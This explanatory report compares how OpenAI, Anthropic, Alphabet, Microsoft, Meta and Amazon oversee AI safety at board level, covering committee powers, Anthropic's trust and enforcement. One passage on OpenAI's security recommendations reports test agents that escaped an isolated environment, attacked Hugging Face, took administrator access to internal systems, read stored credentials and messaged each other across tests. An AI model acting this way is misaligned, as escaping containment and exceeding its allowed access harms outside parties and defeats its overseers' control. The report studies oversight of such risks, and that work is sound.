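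The thresholds come from OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Suppose a model scores just below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but outside testers find that one widely available tool makes it much better at hacking. Managers could correctly say that the framework allows the launch, but the committee could still stop it under clause 11.

This is probably the most useful part of the memorandum. A framework covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written, and managers can adjust its tests, much as Silicon Valley Bank's managers adjusted theirs. They could not bypass the committee this way, because its authority does not depend on the company's own measurements.

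Clause 11 is less clear about the period before a launch, because it mentions halting a release but not stopping a training run or ending the company's own engineers' access to a model. The committee could argue that these are also mitigation measures. Managers could reply that the clause describes halting a release as the most drastic measure. The committee would have a better case under clause 9, which covers model development.

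The Foundation must also notify the attorney general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need permission, and clause 11 sets no minimum notice period. Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice of other major changes, such as a change of control of the Group or a new mission for it, and lets the attorney general hire experts to review them at the Foundation's expense. Clause 19 does not list changes to the committee's authority.

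The Foundation could therefore narrow the committee's powers with one day's notice. Completely removing its power to halt releases would be harder to justify, because under the same clause the committee "will continue to have" that power. A smaller change, such as limiting the committee's reviews to the largest models, would be easier to defend.

### Who can enforce the agreements

The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation. The Group is not a party, so California would have to enforce promises about the Group's conduct mainly through the Foundation, which controls it. The state court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

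The attorneys general can sue over a specific promise or use their general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, since its members would be failing in their duty to the mission. This would be difficult in practice because courts tend to defer to directors who relied on a technical report.

Moving the committee to the Group, or appointing a chair who also sits on the Group's board, would be an obvious breach. Proving that the committee was too passive would be much harder. Outsiders learned how passive Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee was only because examiners had access to the bank, and California would need similar evidence from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain expressed hope that the attorneys general would demand written records, made at the time, of the committee's important decisions.

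The memorandum requires members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet with the California Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior Group staff every quarter. It does not require the SSC's members to attend, though the office could presumably ask to see Kolter.

The Foundation could also try to enforce its contract with the Group, but it would be acting against a company whose board has almost the same members as its own.

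### A second director from outside the Group's board

The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), would join its board and the SSC. Kolter remained chair. The committee had four members in November 2025, so it would have five with Christiano if none of the others has left.

Christiano attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet another condition in the memorandum, that within a year of the restructuring at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair should serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had appointed two other directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards.

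The appointment left the committee's formal powers unchanged but added a member who is openly worried about the company's direction. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, figures he called subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

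Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not do well by that standard, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a charter, minutes or regular reports for it. The closest thing to a charter is probably the written consent of September 2024, which Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release two years later.

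### What became of the five recommendations

The committee's main public work is the recommendations from its 90-day review. OpenAI published these in a short announcement in its own voice and said it was adopting them. It did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot check whether the committee asked for more than the company agreed to.

OpenAI has carried out the recommendation for independent governance most fully. Kolter still chairs the committee, and the agreements with the attorneys general make it harder for the company to move the committee or quietly weaken it. Altman left the committee as part of the same shift to independent governance.

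OpenAI planned to restrict which employees could see what information, hire more staff for round-the-clock security and invest more in protecting its research systems. It was also considering a centre where AI companies could share information about threats.

The plan did not mention attacks by OpenAI's own models. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 agents took part. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and it was not using its tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning on the tests.

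OpenAI may have done everything on the 2024 list and still been unprepared for the breach, so the breach does not prove that the company ignored the recommendation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors them when its staff use them, and adds safeguards against misuse when it releases them.

OpenAI promised to look for more ways to explain its safety work, a commitment so vague that it would be hard to break. It was already publishing system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. It has since published more about that work, including an August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach. However, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI did. The committee has not started publishing regular reports.

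**Work with outside organisations.** In 2024 OpenAI had new agreements with the American and British government AI safety institutes and was looking for more outside testers. After the Hugging Face attack, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside groups that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, under rules on conflicts of interest and publishing results. These plans are a clear improvement on the general promises of 2024.

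The committee was to approve a single safety framework with clear criteria for launching a model. OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

Not For Private Gain calls the framework OpenAI published to comply with SB 53 a "watered-down version" of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework mostly covers models released to outside users, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment. The newer one also omits a commitment to stop further development of models that reach critical capabilities in certain fields. SB 53's fines apply when OpenAI breaks the newer framework, so breaking the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework carries less legal risk.

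The Preparedness Framework is also out of date. OpenAI was supposed to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 the framework still did not mention that the Foundation and the Group were separate, or the committee's power under clause 11. It left safeguards for models with critical capabilities to a later update, which OpenAI had not issued when it classed its Astra model as critical for cyber operations.

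OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the new monitoring would use about 20% extra computing. If the company still follows the 2024 recommendation, the committee has to approve the new version. OpenAI could publish that approval, and any changes the committee asked for, without revealing anything sensitive about its models.

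### What the chair has said about delays

A few days after the agreements with the attorneys general, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025). This fits the wording of clause 11, and it means that the attorneys general mostly protected existing powers and added few new ones.

Kolter described a broad remit for the committee that includes weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, AI agents leaking data after reading malicious text, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. This is a lot to keep up with, especially for part-time directors.

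Kolter said that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the memorandum's "require", but he may just have been speaking politely. If the committee could only ask, managers could refuse, which clauses 9 and 11 seem to rule out. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

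In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company and Altman over its shift toward profit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its questions before a final review had also held up a model on many other occasions. Management had not pushed back, he said. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

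Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes how little it reveals. The testimony does not specify the models, the concerns, the length of the delays or what the company changed before release.

The public record shows no outright refusal by the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the September 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own choice. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has refused a model in private, or whether managers have withdrawn one because they expected the committee to refuse it.

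The lack of pushback is as hard to interpret as the bank chairs' reports that they rarely disagreed with management. Managers may take the SSC seriously enough to accept its requests, as they should with a good committee, or its two formal requests may have taken too little time for anyone to object. A better test would be a launch that managers badly wanted and the committee refused to allow, but there is no public example.

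Confidentiality protects the information the committee sees about weaknesses that criminals could exploit, and it may make managers franker. Neither reason applies to a yearly count of how many models the committee reviewed, delayed and refused, and Kolter gave part of that count in open court.

### Staff and the limits of its remit

The Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee therefore has a good legal basis to ask for its own analysts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff.

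Ten months later Not For Private Gain, whose reports Calvin co-signs, found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the Group. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the known ones worked on grants and general operations. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor's description is partly true, because the Group employs the safety researchers, but it leaves out the Foundation's job of checking their work.

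OpenAI also has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision. That definition determines which matters the committee can block. Releasing a model plainly qualifies, but Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Such a contract may not involve a new model, but it could change what an existing one is used for and who might be harmed.

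The committee's role in the Hugging Face affair is also unclear. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. But as early as May, staff had noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, and in late June the company's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests and advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee at the time.

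The committee's remit could also cover the dismissal of safety researchers. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three then wrote to the SSC and two other groups that they believed were responsible for safety oversight. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press about a new model design and say they followed the company's norms for working with outsiders. They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

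The letter asks OpenAI to avoid designs that make its models harder to monitor, set clear rules for employees who work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors. The company has since announced the first embedded assessors. Managers would normally handle an individual dismissal, but the committee oversees safety "processes and practices", and its directors depend on what employees are willing to report. It could reasonably ask whether employees can still report a problem without fearing for their jobs.

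## Anthropic's board, its safety and risk committee and its trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on a different safeguard from OpenAI's. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of its directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who own no shares in the company. In theory, directors chosen by people who gain nothing from a launch will find it easier to refuse one. The arrangement has had to work inside a listed company since November 19, 2026. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

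Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that shareholders would find it harder to sue directors who prioritized safety, but that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission.

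Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest and would be independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

### Seven seats on the board

The board has seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director as of October 7, just before the company went public. Going public changed who controls three of the seats.

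| Director in early October 2026 | Background | Who elected the seat before the listing | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders | The founders |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and board chair | Common shareholders | The founders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture investor | Preferred shareholders | The founders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
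| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant (Jay Kreps until May) | Software entrepreneur | The trust | The trust |

The trust began with one director out of five, and the number was to rise with time and fundraising, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority.

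The trust's directors soon lost their majority. Kreps resigned in May 2026, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the seat was still empty on October 7. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, he would therefore have had the deciding vote if all three of the trust's directors had opposed him. The trustees could presumably have prevented this by naming a successor to Kreps.

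The trust's majority is also conditional. The charter proposed for the listed company requires additional approval for one of the trust's seats, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Without that approval, the trust can fill only three seats by itself, as many as the founders control.

### The trustees

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to an article quoted in the online essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for terms of one year. Four seats were full in late October 2026:

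- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, including when Congress made risk committees compulsory at large banks.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the government on defence technology.

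The fifth seat has been open since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company while a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. A waiting period of a year or two between the two roles would remove this doubt.

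Kahn writes that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and attend many board meetings. The meetings should help them judge the directors they choose, but most of what they hear there probably comes from the executives they are supposed to keep in check.

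Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that the choice of five people as trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### The founders' share

Anthropic planned to issue a single special share, just before its listing, to a company owned by its seven co-founders. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. The share pays no dividends, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

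The founders can therefore stay in control without keeping most of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each could give away 98% of their holding and still have a say over the controlling vote. All seven have pledged to give away 80%. Public investors share the other 49.9% of votes, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

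Public shareholders would have real influence in one situation. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shares, so the public's majority wins. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four.

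The founders' control also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its requirements, including the one that most directors be independent. If Anthropic uses this exemption, the board's independence will depend even more on the trust's choices.

### What each body could do about a dangerous model

According to Sharma, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, analyses every model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer usually make the final decision, but in one special case the board and the trust must both approve.

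The board could overrule Anthropic's managers, since the directors of any Delaware company can order the chief executive to hold back a product and can dismiss him if he refuses. At Anthropic this takes four votes if every director is present, so the trust's directors could do it only if all their seats were full and they all agreed, or if they won over one of the other directors. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on releases. Without one, a launch goes ahead unless the directors find out about the problem and step in.

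Stopping a launch would cost money. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could probably afford a 90-day delay, but it can hardly pay for that computing power without a steady run of new models. Directors might therefore find it fairly easy to delay one model and much harder to stop releasing better ones.

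Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which Sharma writes "helps oversee model safety and security". This is closer to the first description of OpenAI's committee, as an adviser, than to the power to halt a release that the California memorandum now records. Helping to oversee safety does not imply a right to approve a release, or even to hear about it in advance.

The committee could still be stronger than that phrase suggests, since Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all its powers. The charter would have to settle whether the committee can halt a launch on its own or must ask the full board. It would also have to settle whether the committee's authority extends to training and internal deployment, whether executives can be members, and whether the head of the Frontier Red Team reports to it directly. Even a strong charter would be less secure than OpenAI's arrangement,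 because a board can normally rewrite a committee's charter without telling a state attorney general.

If the two Amodeis stayed off the committee, it could have drawn on only four directors in early October, none of whom had made a career in AI safety. A committee of three would have included most of the outside directors, so it would have offered little of the benefit a larger board gets from having a few specialists.

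The trust seems to influence most launches only through the directors it picks, and its stock carries no vote on general shareholder matters. Anthropic (2026) described it more broadly, as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, went further and said the trust could block important decisions.

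The company must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major steps, which they can act on. The examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, not ordinary product launches. loops presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust's directors oppose such steps.

If the trustees disagreed with their own directors about a launch, they could remove those directors. They would first need replacements ready, because otherwise the three directors whom the founders control would be the whole board. The new directors would then have to read the safety reports, meet and vote. That might be possible within nine days if the trustees had prepared, but replacing directors is better suited to changing a company's direction over a year than to stopping a particular model.

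The founders' share gives them no direct power over releases. Shareholders do not vote on products, and the founders cannot remove the trust's directors by themselves. They influence launches mostly through their jobs, since Dario Amodei runs the company and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board.

No Anthropic trustee or director appears to have said publicly how often the board or the trust has delayed a model, whereas Kolter gave a partial count for OpenAI in court.

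### Who can enforce the trust

Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as the children named in a will, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. It has no beneficiaries in the usual sense, so the trust agreement has to specify who can sue the trustees.

Sharma found that the agreement filed with the prospectus lets the trustees, the company and the founders' company each enforce the trust. An outside investor, or a group of investors, can enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the votes in a defined class of shares for a full year, and they must stay above 10% until the case ends. The class excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. Investors who fall short may still have other legal remedies.

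Few investors could meet this test. Before the listing, reports put Anthropic's likely value at more than $2 trillion. If the shares in the defined class made up half of that value, a 10% stake would cost at least $100 billion, more than Anthropic raised in its listing, which was the largest in history. Anyone who bought shares on the first day would have to wait until November 2027 to sue. A group of large index funds might reach 10% together, but such funds seldom sue companies.

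A high threshold protects trustees from investors who might sue them for being too cautious, but it leaves the public depending on insiders. If the trustees stopped doing their job, those best placed to sue would be the trustees themselves, the company they are supposed to check and the founders who run it. An investor with $100 billion in Anthropic stock would not obviously support delaying a launch either.

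### Who can change it

The trust's share has no expiry date, and Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several parties. Before the listing, loops found that converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Loops guessed that the trust agreement, then still secret, gave a large majority of shareholders some other way to dissolve the trust.

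*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that investors could override the trust. Now that Anthropic has filed the agreement, the concern is more about insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust.

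How well the employees' vote protects the trust depends on whether they would side with it. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to weaken a body that exists to restrain the company. But at OpenAI, employees revolted against the board after it dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors also applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

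An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal. But according to a paper covered by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's directors harmed both investors and the mission the board was meant to protect, because Altman stayed while the directors who cared most about safety left. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they forced out a popular chief executive. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Anthropic's staff would have a formal way to reverse the decision, by voting with the founders.

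### A governance body or a safety body

Mowshowitz, who writes often about AI risk, thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's membership supports his view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, but the current trustees have spent their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

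The trust's choices of directors follow the same pattern. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are all best known for running large companies or their finances. Daniela Amodei said that Narasimhan had spent years getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale, and credited him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. His background is the most relevant on the board, because a drug company has to prove to a regulator that its product is safe before selling it. But unlike drug companies, which test against standards that regulators set, Anthropic largely writes its own.

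Anthropic can reasonably reply that trustees choose directors and do not test models. People who have run large institutions may be good at spotting who will stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke has seen what happens when banks misjudge their own risks. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence even when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, a useful habit in someone who has to listen to a company's optimistic account of its own product.

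Trustees who cannot judge a safety report themselves will struggle to tell whether the directors they chose have understood it. A trustee with a background in AI safety could help the others judge this, and the trust had a vacant seat in late October.

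## Which committee oversees AI at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides building AI models and selling access to them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also runs a search engine, a video site and a large cloud-computing business, and its directors have to oversee all of them. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have similarly varied businesses. All four train advanced models and have published safety frameworks.

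A company's full board can oversee AI itself, or it can add AI to the duties of an existing committee, often the audit committee. It can also create a dedicated committee for AI or for technology in general, much as OpenAI did for safety and security.

Alphabet has assigned oversight of AI to its full board. Microsoft has written AI into the charter of a committee that also covers the environment and public policy. Meta has also assigned AI to a board committee, according to SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that presses companies on behalf of pension funds and other investors.

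### How many companies give AI to a committee

Most listed American companies do not disclose board-level oversight of AI. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, found in *Mind the Governance Gap* that 245 of 3,048 companies, or about 8%, disclosed such oversight as of January 2026. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share was 22% in 2025, according to ISS-Corporate.

The accounting firm EY studied 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup* (2025) reports that 40% of them assigned AI to at least one committee, up from 11% a year earlier. The audit committee was the most common choice, at 21%. AI risk was cited as part of the board's oversight by 48%, and the additional companies probably include some that keep AI with the full board, as Alphabet does.

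These figures measure disclosure. A company can be counted in the 40% by adding a sentence to its annual filing, without any change in what its directors do, so some of the increase from 11% may only reflect new wording.

Dedicated committees are still unusual. Henderson and Smith (2026) report in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* that 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018. Most companies have instead expanded the responsibilities of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. A technology committee may spend as much time on investment plans as on safety, so at most 17% of these boards have a committee like OpenAI's.

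*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, describes surveys in which 65% of American investors wanted every company to disclose how its board oversees AI. 49% wanted that responsibility set out in a committee charter or a similar document.

### Alphabet's full board and its new risk committee

Alphabet's board oversees AI strategy and risk as a whole, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their annual vote. The board describes AI as a regular topic at its full meetings. Seven of its ten members are independent. The other three are the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

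Until October 2025, one Audit and Compliance Committee handled most of Alphabet's risks. In Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), the board said regular reports from that committee and from senior managers kept it involved in AI. The board then split the committee's work between an Audit Committee, which kept responsibility for the accounts and the reliability of the company's infrastructure, and a new Risk and Compliance Committee, which took on the main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks.

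Neither committee's charter mentions AI. The board argues that the new committee covers AI risks "as needed" because they fall under its broad headings. But the charter in Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* excludes from the committee's responsibilities any risks "for which other Board committees or the Board provide direct oversight". If the full board directly oversees AI, as stated in the proxy statement, the committee could reasonably conclude that it isn't responsible for AI. The directors probably don't read the charter so strictly, but it would allow them to.

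The committee can investigate any matter brought to its attention. It has full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Managers responsible for risk can contact it personally at any time. If its members were worried about a new version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, they could read every internal test result and pay an outside laboratory to run more tests.

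They could not then stop the release. The committee's role is to "assist the Board", and the only company policy changes it clearly has the power to approve are those to Alphabet's code of conduct. It reports to the board "as necessary or appropriate", or when the board asks. The full board could order Pichai to hold a model back, as any board could, but no charter requires anyone to ask the board for a decision before a launch.

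Some of the Audit Committee's arrangements are firmer than the risk committee's. The charter in Alphabet's *Audit Committee* requires the committee's chair to meet separately with the head of internal audit at least once a quarter. The committee must also oversee a channel through which employees can raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. The risk committee's charter calls for private meetings with key managers only "as necessary" and provides no similar channel for an engineer who thinks a safety test was faulty. Alphabet could add both arrangements to the risk committee's charter.

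The two committees have the same three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, and Ferguson chairs both. Washington also chairs the pay committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce, a software company. In 2025 the Audit Committee met thirteen times and the risk committee met once. The single meeting is little evidence of how often the risk committee will normally meet, because it existed for only about ten weeks of that year and its charter calls for at least four meetings a year. But separating the committees added no directors, so the same three people still divide their time between the accounts and risk.

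### A committee that came from an antitrust suit

Alphabet presents the new committee as part of the board's commitment to strong oversight, but creating it was also a condition of settling a lawsuit unrelated to dangerous AI models. In December 2021, shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which investors sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. They accused Alphabet's directors and officers of responsibility for anticompetitive practices in advertising, search and its app store.

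Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Alphabet agreed in a settlement to spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance structure, including a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Below the board, a new committee of senior vice presidents would report to Pichai on regulatory matters. Alphabet's lawyers confirmed in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the settlement required the board committee, which did not yet exist. Alphabet had already started to create the management bodies after the suit began.

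The investors alleged that directors had heard repeated warnings and ignored them because insiders controlled the board. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin noted that the settlement seemed designed to make sure warnings reached the board, and asked how that would solve the alleged problem.

Her question applies to any committee that can only advise. Such a committee's warnings help a board that doesn't know about a danger, but they do much less for a board that knows and prefers to go ahead.

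Lin entered the final judgment on October 22, 2025, the day Alphabet adopted the new charter. The court keeps jurisdiction over how the company carries out the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Alphabet would therefore find it hard to abolish the committee soon, so the committee is better protected than most voluntary ones. The protection covers the committee's existence and its compliance work, but a court probably would not read the settlement as requiring the committee to examine AI models.

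### Microsoft's environmental, social and public policy committee

Microsoft's board assigns oversight of AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The committee's charter lists "responsible artificial intelligence", alongside privacy and digital safety, among the effects of technology on society that it helps the board oversee. It also covers environmental sustainability and legal matters concerning competition, trade and national security. According to Microsoft's *Board Committees*, all its members are independent directors.

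Because the Microsoft committee's charter names AI, people at the company and its shareholders can tell which committee is responsible for it. A director who goes a year without hearing about AI can cite the charter when asking for a report.

The committee oversees "policies and programs and related risks", so it would naturally focus on Microsoft's rules for AI rather than on any particular model. Companies commonly use "responsible AI" for matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency. A model that helps a novice make a weapon is certainly a related risk, but the committee could spend years on the more familiar subjects without breaking its charter. Like Alphabet's risk committee, it assists the board, and the charter's description of its role does not include approving or stopping a release.

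The committee also has many subjects to cover. At a company of Microsoft's size, antitrust alone could fill its meetings, and each of the other subjects has its own specialists and regulators.

### Meta and Amazon

Meta's audit and risk oversight committee is the most likely to oversee AI, since it already covers both the accounts and wider risks. SHARE lists Meta among the companies that have assigned AI to a committee but does not name the committee. Combining accounts and risk lets directors who know the company's finances see what a delayed model would cost, but it also means one group must cover both subjects, as happens in practice at Alphabet.

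Amazon is missing from SHARE's list, but the list only gives examples, so this is weak evidence that Amazon has no such arrangement. Amazon does have a nominating and governance committee, which some boards use for social and ethical questions that fit nowhere else. These committees mainly find new directors and review the board's rules. They can make sure that someone on the board understands AI, but they are an odd place to review a model's test results, since boards rarely choose committee members for technical knowledge.

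### What shareholders have asked for

Investors have pressed Alphabet on risk oversight for several years. A proposal published in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) asked for a separate risk committee. Its supporters doubted that the Audit and Compliance Committee could properly oversee data privacy, content and AI on top of its other duties. They cited lawsuits over Google's location tracking, including one the company had settled with 40 state attorneys general. Alphabet created a separate committee two years later, but as a result of the antitrust suit.

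A 2024 proposal would instead have kept the existing committees and added AI to the stated purpose of the Audit and Compliance Committee, according to the text in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024). The committee would also have had to make sure that managers fully carried out Alphabet's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its work on AI. The proposal's supporters could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between those principles and its financial goals.

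SHARE submitted the proposal for the June 2026 meeting on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, with other investors. SHARE asked Alphabet's board to add AI to the Audit Committee's charter, including risks to the human rights of users and other people. It argued that Alphabet had created a gap in oversight in October 2025, when the company removed civil and human rights from the committee's written duties. Those duties had included both since 2020. SHARE also said that Microsoft and Meta had already assigned AI oversight to board committees, as had companies that don't build frontier models, such as Comcast and eBay.

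Under the request, the committee would have reviewed Alphabet's AI strategy and policies and discussed important matters with the full board, but it would not have gained the power to delay a model.

Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, arguing that oversight by all the directors makes accountability clearer and that broad charters let committees adapt as new risks arise. It also pointed to its members' technical knowledge, including that of the founders and the chief executive.

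The argument from flexibility is not very convincing, because a charter can name AI and still leave directors free to discuss other matters. Alphabet's charters name tax, insider trading and currency hedging without limiting directors to those subjects. The argument from expertise is better, but the board relied first on the knowledge of Page, Brin and Pichai. Page and Brin control the company's votes, and Pichai runs the company. Oversight exists partly to check these three people, so their knowledge cannot replace that of independent directors.

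Alphabet's board chair, John Hennessy, is an independent director and a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. He sits on neither the audit committee nor the risk committee, which is a point in favour of Alphabet's choice of the full board, since its discussions include him automatically.

Shareholders rejected the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) compares the four AI proposals on the ballot and estimates how they would have fared without Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. The estimate assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board.

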